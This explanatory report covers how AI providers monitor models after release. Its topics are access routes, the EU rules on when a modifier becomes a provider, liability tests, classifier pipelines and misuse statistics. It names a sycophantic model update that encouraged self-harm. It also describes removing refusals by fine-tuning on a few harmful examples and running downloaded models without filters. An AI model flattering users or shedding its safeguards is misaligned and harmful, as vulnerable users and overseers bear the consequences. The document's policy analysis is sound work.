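# How far AI model providers must monitor modification and misuse of their models after release

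## What happens to a model after release, and who can see it

Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of information about a product after it goes on the market. Drug companies have done it for decades. It is newer for developers of AI models, and unusual because customers can retrain a model after they get it, some of them on computers the developer never learns about.

An AI model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them by training the program on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Everyone else has to send requests to a computer that runs it. What a developer can observe depends mostly on whose computer that is.

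A model's provider is the company that develops it and releases it under its own name, as OpenAI does with the GPT models and Anthropic does with Claude. In explaining the EU's AI Act, the European Commission also counts a company as a provider if it has someone else build the model and then markets it as its own. A model can be released as a download, but the Commission also considers it to have reached the market when it first becomes available through a programming interface, a cloud service or a finished application. A downstream modifier is anyone other than the provider who changes the released model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. The user is the person typing into the chatbot.

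Intermediaries often stand between a model's provider and its users. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models for business customers. Model-sharing platforms store model files that anyone can upload or download. Hugging Face, the main one, hosts more than two million models. One company can have several roles. Google provides Gemini and also hosts Anthropic's Claude for its cloud customers.

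### Four routes from provider to user

The simplest way to offer a model is through the provider's own chat service or its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. Every request to such a hosted model, and every answer, passes through the provider's computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, the developer can therefore monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

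A provider that hosts a model can see the text going in and out, but has to guess at users' purposes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that hosted providers' view of what people actually do with a model "remains narrow". A request to tidy up a list of patients could come from a hospital or from someone who has stolen the list. The provider may also have agreed not to keep any of the text, since some business customers have contracts for zero data retention. For its most capable models, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Eligible customers can still get a temporary exemption.

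Customers can change a model's behavior by having it fine-tuned on the provider's service. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives ten examples as the minimum and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the examples and OpenAI does the training. OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. A model that passes stays on OpenAI's service, so the provider can see the training data, the tuned model and later requests. This gives the provider at least as full a view of a modification as any other route.

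OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Their existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. According to the software vendor Tessl, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Claude. Some of OpenAI's customers will presumably switch to downloadable models, and OpenAI will not be able to see what they train.

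On the third route, the provider licenses a copy of its model to a cloud company, which offers it to its own customers. What the provider can then see depends more on the contract than on the technology, and terms can differ even for the same model, as they do for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies a provider's software into accounts that AWS staff own and operate. Providers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days to search it for abuse, and its staff may review what the automated filters flag. AWS does not pass the stored material to Anthropic, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud also keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, but its customers must agree to share that traffic with Anthropic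 to use the model.

Microsoft's arrangement for Claude differs because Anthropic runs the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, flagged content stays there for Anthropic to review, while filter scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. This is close to how an ordinary hosted model works. For other companies' models that Microsoft hosts and sells by usage, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that Microsoft withholds prompts and outputs from the provider but may share customers' contact details and how much they use the model. The provider can therefore learn that a firm uses its model heavily, but not what for. Microsoft also screens fine-tuning data and tests the tuned models on its Azure cloud, as OpenAI does on its own service.

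The last route is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", though most providers keep back the training data and code. The provider can see only the downloads, and can count them only roughly. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including, according to its *Models Download Stats*, requests that check a file's details without fetching it. One company whose servers reload a model every night can look like hundreds of users. Organisations on a paid plan get daily totals for each model. For a further fee, Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers a log of individual requests with the time, country and a scrambled user ID that nobody can turn back into a name.

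A provider can learn more by restricting access to the files. Users of such a "gated" model must share their username and email address with its author, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Meta's review of each applicant's information can take several days, according to its *Hugging Face* guide to the Llama models. Gating shows the provider who downloaded the files directly, but not what those people do with them or who else receives copies.

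*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that once a model has been downloaded, another party can retrain it, merge it with others, compress it, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and redistribute the result without the developer's knowledge. A company that hosts a downloaded model as a paid service can still see its own customers' requests, just as a provider would. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues note, so many people probably use them through such a host. However, the host may have no dealings with the provider.

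The provider also cannot take back an open-weight model after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt theirs. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

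The table sets out what the provider can observe on each route.

| Route | Prompts and answers | Fine-tuning data | Customer's identity | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own chat service or API | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | Does not arise | Account details | Volume and timing of use |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's service | Yes, as above | Yes | Account details | Safety tests of the tuned model |
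| Licensed copy on another company's cloud | Depends on the contract: from nothing (AWS) to full sharing (Fable 5 at Google) | Usually only the cloud company has it | Sometimes contact details | Sometimes volume of use |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing | Nothing | Username and email address if the model is gated | Download counts |

A provider can release a model through several of these routes at once. Claude Fable 5.2 is available in Anthropic's own applications and on all three major cloud platforms, so whether Anthropic can see a particular misuse of the model may depend on where the customer bought access.

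### Jailbreaks, fine-tunes, unofficial copies and plain compliance

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, without changing the model. The user might present a forbidden request as fiction, or split it into harmless-looking steps. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models. A provider that hosts its model receives the text of the jailbreak but has difficulty recognising it among millions of other requests. If the model has been downloaded, only the person running it has the text.

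Fine-tuning changes a model, usually for ordinary reasons, such as giving it a hospital's vocabulary or a retailer's tone. But training on common, harmless datasets can also weaken the model's safeguards by accident, a finding that Tse and colleagues list among the accident risks of open weights. The hospital could end up with a model that refuses less often than the original did, without the hospital or the provider noticing.

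An unofficial modified copy is a changed model that a third party publishes for others to use. Many are made for innocent reasons, such as compressing the model to run on a laptop. Others are uncensored models, from which someone has removed the trained refusals. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An unofficial copy may be on a public page under a name that includes the original model's, where the provider can find it with a simple search, but the provider can't see what people do with it.

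Some cases fit none of these descriptions. For example, providers often use separate filters to check a model's inputs and outputs, but a person who downloads the model can run it without them. This removes a layer of protection without changing the weights or putting a trick in the input.

Much misuse requires neither a jailbreak nor a modified model, because the model simply complies. A fraudster who asks for a polite letter about an overdue invoice gets one, as an honest bookkeeper would. The harm comes from how the letter is used, which a single request may not reveal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through credentials stolen from business customers and warns that the most sophisticated operations can spread their tasks over many sessions and accounts. A provider that searched only for jailbreaks would miss much of this misuse.

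### To look, to record, to report, to act

The word "monitoring" covers four things that a provider might have to do. Looking means searching for misuse, modification or harm. Recording means keeping what the search finds, or raw material that might reveal something later. Reporting means telling someone outside the company, usually an authority. Acting means responding to the problem, for example by closing an account, repairing a safeguard or withdrawing the model.

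Suppose a fictional provider, Alder, hosts a model, and a gang uses it to write phone scripts in which the caller poses as a grandson who needs bail money. Alder's filter flags forty such conversations from one account (looking). Alder stores them with the account details (recording), sends them to the police (reporting) and closes the account (acting).

If Alder only had to look for misuse, it could delete the forty conversations the same evening and have nothing to compare when the gang came back under another name. If it only had to keep records, nobody would read the conversations until the police arrived with a warrant. If it only had to report misuse, the duty would matter only once a victim's daughter wrote in with evidence. If it only had to act on what it knew, it could close the account without telling anyone, and the gang would move to a competitor that had never heard of it.

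Legislators have required companies to report misuse, and to keep some records of it, without requiring them to look for it. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and the U.S. Code (2022) provides fines for a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so. The same section states that nothing in it requires the company to monitor any user. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, the fine for a first failure is now up to $850,000 for the largest services, and a company that files a report must preserve the reported content for a year. A company that never looks will have little to report, but it can still comply with the statute.

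The law can separate these duties in other ways too. A legislature worried about privacy could require automatic scanning of live traffic but forbid storing it. It could also order companies to keep logs for a fixed period in case a court asks for them, with nobody reading them in the meantime. A court can order a provider to cut off a named customer whom the provider has never investigated, kept a file on or reported to anyone. The EU's rule on serious incidents for the most capable models combines several of the duties, which the European Commission summarises as "track, document, and report".

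Contracts can also divide the four tasks among different companies. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, Anthropic's software searches the traffic for signs of serious misuse, the customer can keep the record in its own cloud storage, and the flags go to the customer's staff, who decide what to do. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say who, if anyone, should tell an authority. On Amazon's service, the provider has almost no role. AWS runs the detection, stores the traffic, may report child abuse material and can suspend the customer. A law that placed all four duties on "the provider" of a model sold there would bind a company that cannot read the conversations.

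A provider that releases downloadable weights cannot fulfill a duty to monitor how the model is used, but it can still fulfill some other duties. If a security researcher sends it proof that someone is using an altered copy of its model to write malware, the provider can keep the evidence, pass it to an authority and ask the platform to take the copy down, although it could not have discovered the malware by itself.

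## When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

A law that puts duties on "the provider" of a model has to define who that is after someone else changes the model. A modification is a change to what the provider released, usually to the weights, so a jailbreak doesn't count. Whoever modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the change is big enough, and most changes aren't. The EU measures this mainly by how much training the change took. Most older tests for altered products look at how the change affected the product's risks.

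### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act states that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but it has no test for when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion for such a difference is that the modifier's training used more than a third of the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used to train the original model.

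The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It set the threshold as a fraction because the same training data takes more operations on a larger model. The April 2025 draft had a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A company could have crossed it by fine-tuning a model of 400 billion parameters on little more than a billion tokens (word fragments).

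If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the threshold depends on the type of model. It is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. Since 10^25 and 10^23 are roughly where these two categories begin, a modifier who lacks the real figure will usually face a lower threshold than one who has it.

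According to *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025), the draft also had a rule against splitting up the work. A modifier would have become a provider if its training pushed the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. The final guidelines contain no such rule. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, add 2 × 10^24 and cross the systemic-risk threshold while using less than a third of the original compute.

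A modifier that becomes a provider must document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it generally needs a representative there. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The Commission expressly limits the documentation, copyright policy and data summary to the modification, but sets no such limit on the systemic-risk duties.

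The original provider keeps its duties for the model it released. Both companies may have to comply, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, postponing the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. An independent guide of the same title reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, and model providers' duties had applied since August 2025. The one-third figure was never in the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. In a later set of answers, the AI Office linked responsibility for a modified model to the level of modification and to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

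### A fine-tune far below the line

The European Commission accepts approximating the training compute of many large language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23.

Fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so in practice the modifier would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original provider did to reach the threshold, which here means five trillion.

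Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, or far fewer, can remove a model's trained refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. So little training is enough because the model already has the knowledge from its original training, and fine-tuning only has to undo its tendency to withhold it.

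The threshold measures how much training a modifier did. This is a reasonable guide to whether the model has learned much that is new and whether there is enough new data to be worth documenting, but a very poor guide to whether the safeguards still work. The Commission could in principle treat the removal of refusals as a significant change in systemic risk, regardless of how much compute was used. But it has given no sign that it will, and it says in its published answers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they cross the one-third threshold.

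The Commission justifies moving the systemic-risk duties to anyone who heavily modifies a model by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes. Removing a model's refusals is among the easiest to foresee, because many uncensored models are already in circulation. A provider can plan for this before release, even if it cannot monitor any copies afterwards.

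### Older tests for altered products

The AI Act has a different test for high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment. The test is whether there has been a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed whether the system met the Act's requirements, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It does not depend on the amount of computation used. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to this definition.

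Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT to evaluate a few job candidates. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that companies outside high-risk areas may have to support other companies in this way.

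The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It applies to software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is also liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in the parts they did not change. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, the Directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

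Hacker and Holweg want the Directive and the AI Act to match, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the Directive. But the Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, and a court could treat someone who removes a model's refusals as a manufacturer even though the Commission does not treat them as a provider. If judges read the Directive's definition of a substantial modification literally, however, the modifier may escape liability because the original provider was careful. A careful provider will list the removal of refusals in its risk assessment, so the manufacturer will have foreseen the change and it may not count as substantial.

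The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "remanufacturer" for anyone who significantly changes a finished medical device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. A workshop that restores an infusion pump to its original specification is servicing it. If the workshop installs software that lets the pump exceed its specified dose rate, it is remanufacturing the pump and takes on a manufacturer's duties, including reporting deaths and serious injuries. By analogy, an AI model's trained refusals resemble a safety specification, so removing them would be remanufacturing, however little computation it took.

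In American injury lawsuits, a manufacturer can argue that someone substantially altered the product after sale and that the alteration caused the harm. Courts have disagreed about alterations that the manufacturer could foresee. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a customer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard. An Ohio court took a stricter view in 1995, writing that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can itself be a design defect (quoted in Hacker and Holweg).

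A provider of open weights could meet the New York standard by warning users not to run the model without its safeguards. Under the Ohio approach, a court might also consider whether the provider could have made the model's refusals harder to remove. American courts have not settled how far either rule applies to a downloadable model.

### Four hard cases

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and can take minutes. When the European Commission calculates a merged model's total compute, it includes the compute used to train the models that went into it. It does not make clear whether this also counts as compute used for the modification. If it does, a hobbyist who averages two equally large models crosses the one-third threshold; otherwise, almost no merge will. Many merges combine two fine-tunes of the same original, so adding up their totals would also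 count the original's training twice.

If a provider merges its own models, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue. If someone else merges models, each original provider keeps its duties for the model it released, but no one clearly has duties for the merged model.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with less precision. It usually takes little or no training, so whoever does it stays well below the training threshold for becoming responsible for the model. The copy is meant to behave like the original, so it makes sense to treat it as the original provider's model, and that provider's duties should continue.

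Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Hacker and Holweg regard the result as a new model whose maker is the provider, so in their view the original provider has no duties for it. However, the Commission does not count the large model's training compute towards the small one's total. A small model could therefore have much of the ability of a model with systemic risk and still fall far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

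Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which users load alongside the model. Whoever trains the adapter can publish it without distributing the model. The combination may exist only on users' own computers, so there may be no modified model on the market and therefore no provider of one. The Commission's guidelines do not address this case.

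The adapter's size is also a poor guide to the computation used to train it. Training still runs the text through the whole model, so a file of a few dozen megabytes can take more than half the computation of an ordinary fine-tune on the same data. Very little changes for the original provider, because people still download from it the same file it released, and its duties for that file continue. Liability law may apply more easily to the adapter's author, since the Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and someone who sells an adapter could be its manufacturer.

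The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model on a service like OpenAI's, the provider keeps the weights, so the provider would count as the modifier. If so, the tuned model is still the provider's own, and the provider has the same duties as before, however much training the customer pays for.

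The Product Liability Directive also treats a modification that the manufacturer authorises as within the manufacturer's control. Hacker and Holweg would give more weight to the customer's data, and would make the customer a provider if that data were biased or dangerous. That seems reasonable as an additional duty, but it is no reason to excuse the company that can see both the data and the tuned model.

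### Counting compute or assessing risk

Compute is a practical test because a company can estimate it before starting work. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices can be confident that it has not become a provider. A pure risk test would cost much more, because even small fine-tunes can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Every modifier would have to run extensive tests to rule this out, and many could not afford them. But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

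Hacker and Holweg object that it misses too much, including changes that involve no training, such as giving a model new standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If that organisation does not count as a provider, nobody has to test the resulting bot, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. They were responding to the draft guidelines, but under the final version, nobody would have to test a hate bot made from a small dataset either.

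Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of whom the change could harm. If the check shows a major risk, the modifier would become a provider regardless of how much compute the change used. A model that searches an ordinary company archive would pass, while one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might not. Changing the weights to remove refusals would usually make the modifier a provider. They also suggest a level of duties for modifiers between a provider's full obligations and none.

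This check would work better than compute alone for companies that want to comply. It would do less about people who remove safeguards on purpose, because the modifier carries it out. Someone who publishes an uncensored model under a pseudonym has little reason to document a check. Many of these people may also fall outside the rules. The AI Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free, and a hobbyist's upload may not qualify. The Product Liability Directive has a similar exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

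When harm occurs, Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by testing the original model. Its provider would be liable if it produces the harmful output in a statistically significant share of tests, and the modifier would be liable if only the modified version does. This works well for their example of an insurance chatbot that discriminates against some customers, but less well for an uncensored model. If the original refuses to explain how to make a weapon and the modified copy explains it, the modifier would bear all the liability, even though the model learned the information during the original provider's training.

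Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues for dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, which allows both the modifier and the original provider to be held responsible. The modifier controls the altered copy and should answer for releasing it. The original provider could foresee the alteration and had the means to test for it before release, so it should answer for its decision to release the model, even after someone else has changed it.

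## What providers can and may observe on their own services

A provider that hosts its model receives every conversation, but no company could employ enough people to read them all. Software first scans the conversations and flags a small share for further checks, and staff investigate a few of those cases. Most of what outsiders know about this monitoring comes from the companies themselves.

### From a flagged message to a closed account

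Providers leave most of the first reading to classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as "possible fraud" and "no problem". Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or fine-tuned to recognise one type of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. The provider decides whether a positive result blocks the message or only marks the account for later attention.

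Anthropic also checks separately for images of child sexual abuse. It computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each image uploaded to its own products and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence, but this only works for images already catalogued, so Anthropic uses a classifier to look for new ones. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material. Hash matches accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for 2,018 (Anthropic, 2026).

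Some misuse cannot be detected from any single message. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented members chatted with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that no individual exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a buyer for a Moscow design bureau used Claude to get round European export controls, making mundane requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

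Providers therefore also look at accounts. They can compare payment cards, network addresses and times of use, and notice when hundreds of supposedly separate customers behave alike. Anthropic uses such metadata to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so that it can close them together, and it can require users it suspects to prove their identity. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning into its Qwen models.

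If something looks serious, human investigators take over. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers and sometimes shares its findings with governments or other companies.

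Anthropic began one investigation in May 2026, after a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because of the military connection. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic would not have found the platform if it had stopped at the blocked request. It banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

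Investigators also have to decide whether to warn anyone outside the company. OpenAI faced this decision over an account it had closed months before the account's owner carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

### Tuned models, bounties and counting without reading

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers needs to check both the training examples and the tuned model. A scan of the examples will catch a dataset full of fraudulent letters but miss harmless examples that happen to weaken the model's refusals. Tests of the tuned model can reveal the damage if they cover the behaviour that changed. A model whose safeguards have weakened on a narrow subject outside OpenAI's 13 categories of harm could still pass.

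A fine-tuned model is easier to check than a user's conversation, which happens once and may be ambiguous. The provider can ask the model thousands of questions and repeat the test if the result is unclear. The provider can also keep running its classifiers on the model's traffic, so a model that passes the test by mistake is still monitored.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that the provider missed. Anthropic pays people who report flaws in its models through private "bug bounty" programmes on HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. It also has a public form for reporting security flaws. The EU's Code of Practice includes bug bounties among its monitoring methods. A provider can learn from a bounty report that a jailbreak works, but not whether anyone has used it for harm. To find that out, the provider has to search its past traffic for similar messages, which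 it can only do if it kept them. Bounties can also go to attackers. One attacker whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

Aggregate analysis lets a provider see how people generally use its model without showing staff the individual conversations. Software summarises each conversation, leaves out identifying details, groups similar summaries and labels each group. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. They might learn that several thousand people asked about tax forms last week, but not who those people were or what they earned. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, works roughly like this.

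Grouping similar conversations can reveal a new kind of scam that nobody has built a classifier for. It is much less useful for finding a small number of dangerous users. If every group must contain at least 1,000 conversations, the forty phone scripts from Alder's bail-money gang will end up in a larger group with a label such as "writing dialogue". Lowering the minimum would make the gang easier to find, but it would also make it easier to identify other users.

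### What the misuse reports disclose

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since 2024. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, including covert propaganda and deceptive job offers. Four of the ten probably came from China. In the October edition, OpenAI noted that more of the groups it banned were using several companies' models. No single provider sees the whole of such an operation. One Russian operation, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's video generator.

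The cases in 2026 were similar. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI announced bans on accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably Chinese, that wrote social media posts against new data centres in the United States. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts behind a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel but probably originated in Russia.

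Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, surveillance and weapons development. Several attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners. To the provider, such misuse at first looks like heavier use by an existing customer.

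Google's reports use a wider range of sources. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's research and break-ins that its Mandiant business investigated for clients, so Google may not have found every case in its reports by monitoring Gemini. In the announcement of a related report, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker using a previously unknown software flaw that it believes AI helped to exploit. In February, Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models' abilities, and said that it had disabled accounts.

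These reports show that providers can find serious misuse, but they are a poor guide to how much there is. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It sometimes explains how it found them, as with the chikungunya application, but it says little more about the ShinyHunters extortion group than that it detected and banned the accounts. A separate Anthropic study analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so 832 is not a total either.

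Anthropic publishes totals for all bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported more than twice as many for the second half. The number then rose almost eightfold.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
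| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The eightfold rise in bans does not show that dangerous use rose eightfold. The total includes people who broke the consumer terms or used Claude from an unsupported country, and one reseller can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason. Appeals may succeed more often because Anthropic's detection has become less accurate, or because it now reviews appeals more generously. Their success rate is not an error rate for all bans, because a fraudster with a thousand disposable accounts has little reason to appeal.

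Figures for child abuse material have similar problems, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's are a count of offenders. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when hash matching was the only detection method it described. In the first half of 2026 it gave a figure of 15,079, but by then it was also using a classifier and counting reports instead of pieces of content, so much of the increase may come from better detection and the different way of counting. OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same period. That is about eight times Anthropic's number, but OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025 explained that the company may file several reports about one user or one image.

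Even formal reporting categories can mislead. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI classifies some warnings to users as suspensions of service in its figures for EU regulators, and counts two actions against the same piece of content separately.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a provider handles 10 million conversations and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It produces:

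- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%

Staff would have to open about 106 flagged conversations to find a dangerous one. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones 100,000 to one.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 dangerous conversations, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the provider would get about 1,000 false alarms, and 8.7% of all alarms would be real.

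How much the false alarms matter depends on what the provider does next. If it blocks the message, 10,000 people get an unhelpful answer and can try again. If it closes the account, 10,000 innocent people lose access and any work they kept there. It makes sense to let software block messages by itself but require another check before a ban or a call to the police.

That check can begin with a slower, more expensive model that reads only the flagged conversations. Suppose it keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

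| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
| After the second model | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 841 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read everything the first classifier flagged. Reading what remains after the second model would take about 24 hours, but the provider would miss about 14 dangerous conversations instead of five. The second model will also tend to do worse than it did in general tests, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones the first classifier wrongly flagged.

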